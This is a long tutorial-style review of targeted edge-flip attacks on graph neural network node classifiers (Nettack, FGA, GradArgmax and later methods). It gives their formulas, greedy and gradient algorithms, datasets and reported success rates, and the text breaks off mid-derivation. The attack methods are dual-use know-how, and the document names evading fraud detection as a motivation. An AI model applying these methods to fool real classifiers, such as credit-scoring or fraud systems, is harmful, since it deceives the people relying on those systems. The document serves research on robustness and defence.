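# Targeted structure attacks on graph neural networks, from Nettack through FGA to NAG

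## What is a targeted attack on a graph neural network, and how is its success measured?

A graph neural network (GNN) computes an output for each node of a graph from that node's features and those of nearby nodes. A targeted attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the network misclassify one chosen node. Sometimes a single added or deleted edge is enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks and introduced an attack method, Nettack.

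The usual worry is fraud. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to customers with good credit. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a more benign use that poses the same technical problem, in which people in a social network who do not want analysts to identify them could rewire a few of their own links.

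### Node classification and the GCN

Most of this work concerns node classification, and most examples are citation graphs. Each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a feature vector, which typically records the words it contains, and a single class, which is its subject area. Only a few papers have classes that are known in advance. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven classes, that comes to 140 labels, and the network has to predict the rest.

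Two matrices describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with A_ij = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), turns these into class probabilities Z:

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W1 ) W2 )

The innermost product, X W1, applies a matrix of learned weights to each paper's features separately. In Kipf and Welling's set-up for Cora, it compresses 1,433 word indicators into 16 numbers. Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's 16 numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. W2 converts the 16 numbers into one score per class, the second Â mixes those scores between neighbours, and softmax converts each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training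 adjusts W1 and W2 to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over labelled nodes of −ln(probability given to the correct class).

Â is the normalised adjacency matrix, D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2). Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so the sum includes the node's own features. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry d̃_i is the number of links node i has, including its self-link. A linked pair i and j therefore has weight 1/√(d̃_i d̃_j) in the sum.

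The edges carry much of the information. Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, while a network with the same features and no edges classified 55.1% correctly. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap, with accuracy rising from 53% to 71% after a single round of mixing.

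Mixing helps on these graphs because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Graphs like Cora and Citeseer, in which linked nodes mostly share a class, are called homophilic, and graphs in which they mostly do not are called heterophilic. Nearly all the attacks described below were developed on homophilic graphs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in testing them on both kinds.

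### Why one edge can change a node's class

An attacker can change what a GCN computes for a paper by adding a single edge. Suppose the paper has two neighbours, each with one further link. All three have d̃ = 3, so the first mixing step gives the paper's own numbers and each neighbour's numbers a weight of 1/3. If the attacker then adds an edge to an unrelated paper that previously had one link, the first paper's d̃ rises to 4. Its own weight falls to 1/4, each old neighbour's weight falls to about 0.29, and the unrelated paper also gets a weight of about 0.29. About a quarter of what the GCN computes for the first paper in this step now comes from a paper on another subject, even though the first paper's text is unchanged.

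If the paper had started with 99 such neighbours, the new neighbour's share would have been about one per cent. This is the basic reason well-connected nodes are harder to attack.

The second multiplication by Â repeats the mixing, so the node also receives features from its neighbours' neighbours. As Zügner and colleagues point out, a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on the node's two-hop neighbourhood. If the weights W1 and W2 stay fixed, adding or deleting an edge whose ends both lie more than two links from the node does not change its prediction. Closer changes can affect the prediction even when they do not touch the node itself, because they alter what its neighbours pass on.

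### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The target node is the node whose class the attacker wants to change. An edge flip adds one missing edge or deletes one existing edge, and a structure attack uses only edge flips. Nettack can also change features. An attack is "targeted" because the attacker chooses which node to attack; for all the methods here, any wrong class will do. Global attacks lower accuracy over the whole graph, and the best known of them is Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019.

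Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, whose edges the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the target is itself the attacker node, so every edge flip has one end at the target. In an indirect, or "influencer", attack, the attacker can change only edges elsewhere. Chen and colleagues (2018) add an "unlimited" attack, in which the attacker may flip any edge in the graph.

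The budget Δ caps the number of edge flips. In symbols, if A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, the sum of |A_uv − A′_uv| over all pairs u < v must not exceed Δ. How large a budget is reasonable is anyone's guess, and practice varies a lot:

- Zügner and colleagues allow the target's number of links plus two, on the grounds that well-connected nodes need more changes.
- Chen and colleagues allow up to 20 flips for every target, which on Cora is five times the number of links an average paper has.
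- Ngo and colleagues test budgets from one to five.
- Chen and Zhou (2024), in *AGSOA*, limit the change in the graph's total degree instead. Under that rule an added edge and a deleted edge cancel out, so their budget does not strictly cap the number of flips.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the survey by Jin and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the parameters of the victim model (the model under attack), the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the training labels, so they can train a surrogate model, choose edge flips that fool it, and hope that the same flips fool the victim. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels, and can at most see the graph and query the victim for outputs.

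Authors use the terms "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call an attack black-box when they choose flips with a GCN and apply them to a different kind of model. Because they train that GCN on labels, the attack would count as gray-box under the survey's definitions. The survey lists Nettack as gray-box and the Fast Gradient Attack as white-box, but the white-box label reflects how the attack's inventors first used it more than the method itself. An attacker can compute the same gradient on a surrogate, as Ngo and colleagues do.

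### Evasion, poisoning and the bi-level problem

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the graph before or after the victim model is trained. In an evasion attack, the model has been trained on the clean graph and its weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the model is trained on the altered graph.

Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the natural case here. In image classification, the test images usually play no part in training, whereas the unlabelled papers in a citation graph are present from the start, and their features and edges enter the computation every time the GCN multiplies by Â. Learning with the nodes to classify already present during training is called transductive learning. Anyone who wants predictions for an altered graph will normally train on that altered graph. Evasion still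 fits a model that its operator trains once and leaves running while the graph changes.

For a structure attack on target node v, the poisoning problem that Zügner and colleagues pose is to choose A′ within the budget so as to maximise

max over c ≠ c_old of [ ln Z*(v, c) − ln Z*(v, c_old) ]

where c_old is the target's original class and Z* is the output of a GCN with weights θ* = argmin L(θ; A′, X). The expression in brackets is positive once some other class has overtaken the original one. The difficulty lies in θ*. The attacker is optimising over graphs, and the quality of each graph depends on the result of a second optimisation, the victim's training, which has to run again for every candidate. That makes it a bi-level problem. For evasion the inner step disappears, because θ* comes from the clean graph once and for all.

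Brute force is infeasible because a direct attack on one Cora paper with five edge flips has around 10^15 candidate graphs, and each would need its own training run. The methods in this line avoid training a model for every candidate by choosing flips one at a time against a model with fixed weights. The experimenters then retrain the victim model on the altered graph to check whether the attack still works.

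### Measuring success

The basic measure for a single node is its classification margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a GCN gives a node probability 0.7 for its true class and 0.2 for the next most likely class, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. If the margin is positive but small, adding or removing one edge may be enough to cause a misclassification.

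The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets that the victim model misclassifies after at most a given number of edge flips, called the budget. Some papers call it the misclassification rate. The rate means little without the budget, since almost any competent attack approaches 100% on a sparse graph if it may change enough edges.

Chen and colleagues therefore also report AML, the average number of modified links needed for success. They stop each attack at 20 flips and count a failure as 20. If nine targets out of ten change class after two flips and the tenth never does, the AML is (9 × 2 + 20)/10 = 3.8, which doesn't match the result for any of the ten. A low AML means an efficient attack, but the measure combines the number of flips in successful attacks with the failure rate, and the cap of 20 determines how much each failure raises the average.

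A success rate should count only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, because a GCN gets some nodes wrong even on a clean graph. Zügner and colleagues pick targets only from correctly classified nodes, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MGA*, exclude nodes that the classifier may get wrong without any attack. Chen and Zhou's formula for the misclassification rate has no such correction. On Cora they report 43.2% against a GCN for an attack that changes edges at random, while Chen and colleagues in 2018 reported 6.31% for a random attack with 20 flips. The first attack changes edges at the targets and the second changes them anywhere in the graph, so the gap has more than one possible cause. It is still wide enough that rates from different papers should not be ranked together. The way experimenters choose targets from the correctly classified nodes also matters.

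### The datasets

Three small graphs recur throughout. Cora and Citeseer are citation graphs with seven and six classes. Pol.Blogs is a graph of links between American political blogs, divided into two classes by political leaning. It is much denser, with an average of about 26 links per blog, compared with four per paper in Cora and three in Citeseer. The same name can refer to different versions of a graph, as the counts of nodes and edges show.

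| Source | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipf and Welling | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,327 / 4,732 | not used |
| Zügner and colleagues | 2,810 / 7,981 (Cora-ML) | 2,110 / 3,757 | 1,222 / 16,714 |
| Chen and colleagues (2018) | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,312 / 4,732 | 1,490 / 19,090 |
| Chen and Zhou | 2,708 / 5,429, and Cora-ML 2,995 / 8,416 | 3,312 / 4,715 | not used |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2,708 / 5,069 | 3,327 / 3,668 | not used |

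Some of these differences are trivial, but others matter. Cora-ML is a different and denser graph than Cora, although Zügner and colleagues label their results on it "Cora". They also keep only the largest connected component, the biggest piece of the graph in which a path joins any two nodes. That removes over a third of Citeseer, mostly papers with few or no links, which should be the easiest targets by the arithmetic above.

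### The methods in order

- 2018: Zügner and colleagues introduce Nettack, which scores each possible change on a simplified GCN.
- 2018: Chen and colleagues introduce the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which ranks edge flips by the gradient of the target's loss.
- 2020: Chen and colleagues, from the same group, add momentum to that gradient in the Momentum Gradient Attack (MGA).
- 2023: Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack Method via Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Rewiring*, present NAG-R, which pairs a Nesterov gradient (NAG) with a rewiring step (the R).
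- 2024: Chen and Zhou propose AGSOA, which averages the gradients of all earlier steps and then adjusts the target's edges by node similarity.

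## How does Nettack decide which edges to change?

Nettack tries every allowed change to the graph on a simplified GCN, makes the one that most damages the target's classification, and repeats until it has used up its budget of changes. Zügner and colleagues designed the simplified model so that each trial takes very little computation.

### Avoiding the bi-level problem

Zügner and colleagues train one surrogate model on the clean graph, freeze its weights, and choose every change against it. This lets them skip the inner step of the poisoning problem, in which the victim trains a new model on every candidate graph. They train the victim model on the altered graph only after choosing the changes. Changes chosen against the old weights may not work on the new ones, so the shortcut has to be tested by experiment. In their conference talk, Zügner and colleagues note that retraining can restore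 the correct predictions.

The surrogate is the two-layer GCN with the ReLU taken out. Without the ReLU, nothing separates the two weight matrices, so they multiply into a single matrix W:

Z′ = softmax( Â² X W )

X W gives each paper a score for each class, based on its own words. Multiplying by Â² mixes those scores over two rounds of neighbours. The softmax can go too, because it subtracts the same amount from the log-probability of every class and so leaves the gaps between classes unchanged. That leaves a simple quantity to maximise for target v, the surrogate loss:

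L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â² X W]_(v,c) − [Â² X W]_(v,c_old)

As in the original problem, a positive value means that another class has overtaken the old one.

### The greedy loop

Even with this model, finding the best set of changes is intractable, so Nettack makes one change at a time:

1. List every edge flip that has at least one end at an attacker node and passes a test on the graph's degrees (explained below).
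2. Score each flip by the surrogate loss that would result from it.
3. Score the allowed feature changes in the same way.
4. Make the change with the highest score, and start again from the altered graph.

Nettack keeps making changes until it has used its whole budget, even after the surrogate's prediction changes. The extra changes widen the gap between the class scores, which should help the attack still work after the model is retrained.

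A small example shows how the scores behave. Take a target paper with two neighbours, each of which has one further link, and suppose all five papers are on the same subject. Elsewhere in the graph are pairs of papers on another subject, each linked only to its partner. Suppose also that every paper's own words score its true subject one point above the other. The surrogate loss at the target is then −1.05. If the attacker may flip four edges at the target, the greedy loop does the following:

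| Flip | Best change available | Surrogate loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link the target to a paper on the other subject | −0.60 |
| 2 | Link it to a paper from a different pair | −0.31 |
| 3 | Delete one of the target's original links | −0.03 |
| 4 | Delete the other original link | +0.38 |

The target changes class at the fourth flip, although three would have been enough. Deleting both original links and adding one new link gives a loss of +0.09. The greedy loop misses this because a deletion is a poor first flip, bringing the loss only to −0.92. Günnemann notes more generally in *Graph Neural Networks* that a failed attack does not prove a model robust, since the attack may have missed a harmful change.

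### Scoring a flip in constant time

In a direct attack on Cora-ML, the attacker must score 2,809 possible edge flips at every step. Each flip changes Â, and recomputing all of Â² every time would be very slow. The attacker needs only the target's row of Â², because X W stays fixed when only edges change. That row is zero outside the target's two-hop neighbourhood.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper gives a quick way to update the entries that remain. Write ã_uk = 1 if u and k are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Then

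[Â²]_uv = 1/√(d̃_u d̃_v) × Σ_k ã_uk ã_kv / d̃_k

The sum runs over the stepping stones between u and v, meaning the nodes k through which information can pass from one to the other in two rounds of mixing. Each contributes 1/d̃_k. Flipping the edge between two nodes m and n changes one link and two link counts, d̃_m and d̃_n. Every term in the sum therefore stays the same except the terms for k = m and k = n. With a prime for values after the flip, the new entry is

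[Â′²]_uv = 1/√(d̃′_u d̃′_v) × ( √(d̃_u d̃_v) [Â²]_uv − ã_um ã_mv / d̃_m − ã_un ã_nv / d̃_n + ã′_um ã′_mv / d̃′_m + ã′_un ã′_nv / d̃′_n )

The formula in the paper is longer because it treats self-links separately, but it gives the same result. For each entry, the attacker undoes the old scaling, removes two old terms, adds two new ones and applies the new scaling. The amount of arithmetic per entry does not depend on the size of the graph.

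The first flip in the example above links the target to an outside paper, which brings that paper's partner within two links of the target. Before the flip, the partner's entry in the target's row is zero. After the flip, the only paper between them is the outside paper, which now has d̃ = 3, so the sum is 1/3. The target has d̃ = 4 and the partner has d̃ = 2, so the new entry is 1/√8 × 1/3, or about 0.12.

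The cost of the whole attack is

O( Δ · |𝒜| · (N · th + D) )

Δ is the budget and |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, which is one in a direct attack. N is the number of nodes in the graph, which is roughly the number of possible flips at each attacker node. D is the number of features, and th is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood. A direct attack with five edge flips on Cora has to score about 13,500 flips, whereas brute force would have to score around 10^15 graphs.

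Zügner and colleagues call the method scalable, while Jin and colleagues write that it cannot handle large graphs. The computation grows only in proportion to N if the two-hop neighbourhood stays small. But the attacker has to check all N possible partners again for every flip and every target, and a target near a well-connected node can have a very large two-hop neighbourhood.

### Changing features

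Feature changes are easier to score because the surrogate's class scores are linear in X. For a given wrong class c, the effect of adding word i to paper u is exactly [Â²]_(v,u) (W_(i,c) − W_(i,c_old)). Deleting the word has the opposite effect.

Nettack restricts which words an attacker may add to a paper. It builds a network of words, linking two words if they have ever appeared in the same paper. A random walk starts at one of the words already in the paper being modified and takes one step. The attacker may add a new word only if the walk would reach it with more than half the highest possible probability. Without this rule, the words Nettack changed most often in attacks on neural-network papers included "david", which none of those papers contained. With it, they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

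Edge flips raised the surrogate loss more than word changes did. Combining them worked best, and about three changes on average were enough to alter the surrogate's prediction on Cora-ML. Nettack can also change edges alone, which is the default in GreatX, a code library that includes a version of the attack.

### The degree test

A budget limits the number of changes but not how odd they look. Zügner and colleagues therefore also require the altered graph to keep a similar degree distribution, meaning the pattern of how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with x links is proportional to x^(−α). They estimate the exponent as

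α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d_i / (d_min − ½) )

where d_i is the number of links of node i, and the sum covers the n nodes with at least d_min links. The GreatX version sets d_min to 2.

The test then compares two explanations of the data. Either a single power law fits the degrees of the original and altered graphs pooled together, or each graph needs its own. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under the power law fitted to it, the test statistic is

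Λ = 2 [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(pooled) ]

Λ is zero when the two graphs have identical degrees and grows as their degrees diverge. Nettack considers only flips that keep Λ below about 0.004. A flip changes the degrees of only two nodes, so this check also takes constant time.

If two large samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test with a p-value of 0.05 would flag a pair only when Λ exceeded 3.84, so it would wrongly flag 5% of pairs from the same power law. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing a manipulated graph. They cannot easily calculate how often that would happen, but they can make it rarer by accepting more false alarms. They therefore set the p-value at 0.95, which lowers the threshold to 0.004 and means the test would wrongly flag 95% of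 such pairs.

The 95% figure makes the test sound stricter than it is, because it applies to two independent samples, whereas an altered graph shares nearly all its degrees with the original. Λ starts at zero, and a few edge flips in a graph of thousands of nodes hardly change it. The constraint matters more in long attacks. In a run of 200 edge flips, Λ kept rising without the constraint. Attacks on the surrogate still succeeded when Zügner and colleagues enforced both the degree and word constraints. A later section discusses whether passing the test keeps an attack from being noticed.

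The test's published likelihood formula also contained a sign error, according to Zügner and colleagues' project page. They corrected it in the paper and in their code in December 2021. Researchers who used the original code before then ran a faulty version of the test.

### How well the attack worked

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pol.Blogs. They gave the surrogate labels for 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for deciding when to stop, and repeated everything on five random splits. In each split they chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly:

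- the 10 with the highest classification margin
- the 10 with the lowest margin
- 20 more at random.

This mix covers both easy and hard targets, but it is not a representative sample. A quarter of the targets are the nodes that were already closest to being misclassified, so the results are better for comparing attacks than for estimating how much of a graph is vulnerable. Other researchers can easily copy the rule because *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, in the documentation for another code library, DeepRobust, points to a script that applies it.

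The budget was the target's number of links plus two. After each attack, the researchers trained each victim model ten times on the altered graph and recorded how often it classified the target correctly. The victims were the ordinary GCN, Column Network (CLN) and DeepWalk. CLN is another neural network that passes information between neighbours. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from the links, without using labels or features, and a logistic regression then classifies the nodes from those vectors.

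The table shows the share of targets that each model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Zügner and colleagues reported these results in a 2019 summary of the work.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | FGSM (gradient) | Random edges | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
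| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Pol.Blogs | GCN | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Pol.Blogs | CLN | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pol.Blogs | DeepWalk | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The figures without an attack are below 1 because the victims misclassified some of the targets, though the surrogate classified them all correctly. Some figures in the original 2018 table are different, and the two largest differences are in the results without an attack. That table gives DeepWalk 0.63 on the clean Pol.Blogs graph, which is probably a mistake, since it gives 0.91 after an influencer attack.

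The direct attack almost always worked against the GCN. In a separate comparison on Cora-ML, it succeeded on nearly every target, whether the GCN's weights stayed fixed or the GCN was retrained after the attack. This is good evidence that Nettack can choose its changes using a fixed linear model as a shortcut. The attack's success against DeepWalk is more surprising, because DeepWalk is not a graph convolutional network and doesn't use node features. Column Network resisted the attack better, especially on Pol.Blogs, where it still classified 46% of the targets correctly.

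Nettack was much weaker as an influencer attack, where it could change only the edges and features of five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. In every row of the table, this did less damage than adding random edges at the target itself, so access to the target's own edges mattered more than a careful choice of changes elsewhere. On the much denser Pol.Blogs graph, the influencer attack barely affected the GCN or DeepWalk. When a target has more than five neighbours, the GreatX version picks the five whose removal would hurt the target's classification most instead of choosing at random, so it may not reproduce the original figures.

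The budget allowed two more changes than the target had links, so an attacker could remove all of the target's links and add two new ones, as happens in the example with five papers. It's therefore not so surprising that even well-connected nodes were easy to attack. After the attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than a hundred. Günnemann gives results for tighter budgets, using edge flips alone against a GCN with fixed weights on Cora-ML. Even with a budget of half the target's links, rounded down, Nettack could change the prediction for almost every node.

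### Why not simply use the gradient?

The FGSM column in the table is the most relevant to the methods that came after Nettack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from image classification, where an attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to every pixel. The gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss, and the attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. Zügner and colleagues adapted the method to graphs by computing the gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix and using it to choose which edges at the target to add or delete.

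The Nettack paper argues that gradients are poorly suited to choosing which edges to change. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, such as a slight change in a pixel's value. An edge is either present or absent, so its entry in the adjacency matrix can only switch between 0 and 1. A gradient attack in effect assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate across that whole jump.

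For several edges, Zügner and colleagues varied the corresponding entry of the adjacency matrix smoothly between 0 and 1 and plotted the actual surrogate loss alongside the gradient's linear approximation. The two were often far apart. In two of the plots, even the gradient's sign was wrong, so it indicated that flipping the edge would harm the target when the flip would actually help, or the reverse.

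The cause is the normalisation in Â. Adding an edge raises d̃ at both ends, which lowers the weight of the new link and of all the target's existing links. The gradient at 0 misses most of the first effect, because the new neighbour's d̃ has not yet gone up. The third flip in the example shows what can go wrong:

| Possible third flip | Rise in surrogate loss according to the gradient | Actual rise |
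|---|---|---|
| Add a link to another outside paper | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Delete one of the original links | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Nettack computes the exact surrogate loss after each edge flip. It therefore avoids adding an edge when deleting one would do more damage, a mistake that an attacker following the gradient can make.

How much this matters in practice is less clear from the results. On Cora-ML, the gradient attack was nearly as good as Nettack against a GCN. In the more precise figures from the talk, 2.7% of predictions were still correct after the gradient attack and 1.0% after Nettack. The gap was wider for DeepWalk, at 9.8% and 2.1%. On Pol.Blogs, the gradient attack did badly. The GCN still classified about 41% of the targets correctly, compared with 6% for Nettack and 36% for random edges.

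The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the gradient attack could change only edges, while Nettack could also change words. That might explain the small gap on the citation graphs when the victim was a GCN. It cannot explain the DeepWalk results, because DeepWalk ignores words and Zügner and colleagues attacked it only by flipping edges. It also cannot explain the results on Pol.Blogs, which has no features to change.

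The random attack is also stronger than its name suggests, because it links the target only to nodes of a different class, which requires knowing the classes. Pol.Blogs has just two classes, so every random link pushes the target towards the same wrong one. This probably explains why random edges did so well there.

Still, the gradient attack is supposed to pick the best edges, so its loss to random ones may be due as much to this version of the attack as to gradients in general. Zügner and colleagues describe their version in a sentence or two and do not say whether they recomputed the gradient after each flip. Chen and colleagues, who published FGA in the same year, reported instead that a gradient attack did better than Nettack.

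### Which edges Nettack chooses

Zügner and colleagues studied the flips in a longer journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). According to Günnemann's summary of the findings, Nettack tends to link the target to nodes that have few links, lie towards the periphery of the graph and have features unlike the target's. When it deletes links, it tends to remove those between the target and well-connected nodes.

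The preference for nodes with few links fits the weights in Â, which give neighbours with fewer links more influence on the target. The preference for dissimilar nodes also makes sense, because a GCN trained on a homophilic graph has learned to use a node's neighbours to predict its class.

The researchers then trained a model to predict from such properties how harmful a flip would be, and used it to attack graphs it had not seen. The model often found effective flips but did not match Nettack. Simple rules about degree and similarity seem to capture much, but not all, of what Nettack does.

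### Partial knowledge and other victims

All the results so far assume that the attacker can see the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tried giving Nettack only part of Cora-ML, starting with the nodes nearest the target. They trained the surrogate on that part alone, copied the chosen changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on the result. A direct attack still worked well when Nettack had 10% of the graph, although it needed more changes than with full knowledge. An influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and many more changes.

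The 10% result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a tenth of Cora-ML is 281 papers, which for most targets probably includes every paper within two links. A two-layer GCN uses only those papers to classify the target. The attacker mainly loses the choice of distant papers to link to.

A comparison by other researchers found clearer limits to Nettack. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) introduced an attack on collective classification, an older family of methods that spread label information along edges without a neural network. The researchers ran this attack and Nettack on a Facebook graph with the same number of edge flips per target, and measured the false-negative rate, the share of targets that the classifier failed to detect.

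Nettack was only slightly stronger than the rival attack against a GCN, where the rival reached a rate of 0.54. Against collective classification, Nettack never got above 0.33, and the rival did much better. Against LINE, which like DeepWalk learns node vectors from links, Nettack reached 0.58 and the rival 0.85. Nettack's flips therefore work best on models close to the one it was built around, and its success against DeepWalk does not mean they will fool any model that uses a graph. On those closer models, it was still among the strongest attacks in several of the 2026 comparisons by Ngo and colleagues, with an average rank between 1.4 and 1.7. Speed was a bigger weakness in the Facebook comparison, where the rival ran orders of magnitude faster.

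## How did FGA replace Nettack's scores with a gradient?

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) computes the derivative of the target's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, instead of trying possible edge flips one by one. It then flips the edge with the largest derivative and repeats. Chen and colleagues published FGA in September 2018, four months after Zügner and colleagues had argued that gradients were poorly suited to graphs. Another group had already presented a gradient attack that July.

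### GradArgmax

In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed attacks for different levels of access to the victim model. One used reinforcement learning and needed only the victim's predicted labels, while another, GradArgmax, needed access to the model's internals.

A GNN normally passes information only along existing edges, so the loss has no derivative for a missing edge. Dai and colleagues give every pair of nodes u and v a coefficient α_uv that multiplies the information passed between them. Setting it to 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all others leaves the model's output unchanged, but the loss now has a derivative for every pair. A positive derivative suggests that adding the edge would raise the loss, and a negative one suggests that deleting it would. Their attack, GradArgmax, picks the pairs whose derivatives are largest in absolute value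 and adds or deletes edges according to the sign.

The node-classification tests were evasion attacks on a GCN with fixed weights. The attacker could delete one edge within two links of the target and could not add any. Dai and colleagues argue that befriending someone with no friends in common would look suspicious, and that deleting several edges might change the node's true class.

The researchers could also find the best single deletion by trying every option. The table gives the GCN's accuracy on the test nodes, in per cent. Pubmed is a third citation graph, and Finance is a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards.

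| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Pubmed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Finance | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 |

GradArgmax did over 90% as much damage as the best possible deletion on the citation graphs, and about two-thirds as much on Finance. That is a good result for a method supposedly unsuited to graphs, but the test only compared deletions with each other, which is the easy case.

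GradArgmax also needs a derivative for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, point out that storing only the existing edges avoids this, but the attack can then only delete edges. They also write that GradArgmax computes its gradient once and chooses every flip from that ranking. This made no difference in tests with a single flip.

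### The FGA algorithm

Chen and colleagues do not cite GradArgmax, though the central idea is the same. They train an ordinary two-layer GCN on the clean graph, ReLU included, and keep its weights fixed while choosing flips. The loss for target t is the cross-entropy for that one node:

L_t = −ln(probability of the true class)

It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, and the attacker wants to raise it.

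Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute the link gradient g_ij = ∂L_t/∂A_ij for every pair of nodes.
2. Average the two directions, so that ĝ_ij = ĝ_ji = (g_ij + g_ji)/2, and set the diagonal to zero.
3. Discard linked pairs with a positive gradient and unlinked pairs with a negative one, since an existing edge cannot be added or a missing one deleted.
4. Take the remaining pair with the largest |ĝ_ij| and add the sign of ĝ_ij to its entry in A, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.
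5. Recompute the gradient on the altered graph and start again, until the budget runs out.

Step 2 averages g_ij and g_ji because differentiation treats A_ij and A_ji as separate variables. The first controls what node i receives from j, and the second controls what j receives from i. A real flip changes both, so its estimated effect is g_ij + g_ji. The average is half of that sum for every pair, so the ranking is the same.

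On Cora, a direct attack can choose from 2,707 node pairs and an unlimited attack from 3.7 million. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the derivatives for all the pairs at once. After the last flip, Chen and colleagues retrain the GCN on the altered graph, so their main test is a poisoning attack.

FGA differs from Nettack in four ways:

- It keeps the ReLU, where Nettack uses a linear surrogate.
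- It estimates the effect of each flip from a derivative, where Nettack computes the exact surrogate loss.
- It has no degree test, so only the budget limits the attack.
- It raises the cross-entropy loss, where Nettack widens the gap between the true class and its strongest rival.

The change in loss function matters least. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises exactly when the gap moves in the attacker's favour. With more classes, its gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability, so an early flip may push the prediction towards several wrong classes at once.

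Li and colleagues point out a practical weakness of cross-entropy. Neural networks are often overconfident, and when they give the true class a probability close to 1, the gradients almost vanish. All of a target's link gradients shrink by the same factor, so FGA's choice would not change in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can erase the differences between them. To avoid this, Li and colleagues' own attack, SGA, divides the class scores by 5 before the softmax.

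### What the derivative gets wrong

A simplified model shows what the attacker loses by using a derivative. Suppose the target's score is the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The target has the value 0.6 and its two neighbours have 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6. The attacker can lower the score either by deleting the neighbour with 1.0 or by linking the target to a new node with 0.1.

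| Flip | Fall predicted by the gradient | Actual fall | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the neighbour with 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Add the node with 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.475 |

The gradient favours the addition, but the deletion does more damage. To see why, let m be the current average, d the number of values in it (counting the target's own), and x the value of the node at the other end of the edge. The values add up to dm, so the actual changes are

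deletion: (dm − x)/(d − 1) − m = (m − x)/(d − 1)

addition: (dm + x)/(d + 1) − m = (x − m)/(d + 1)

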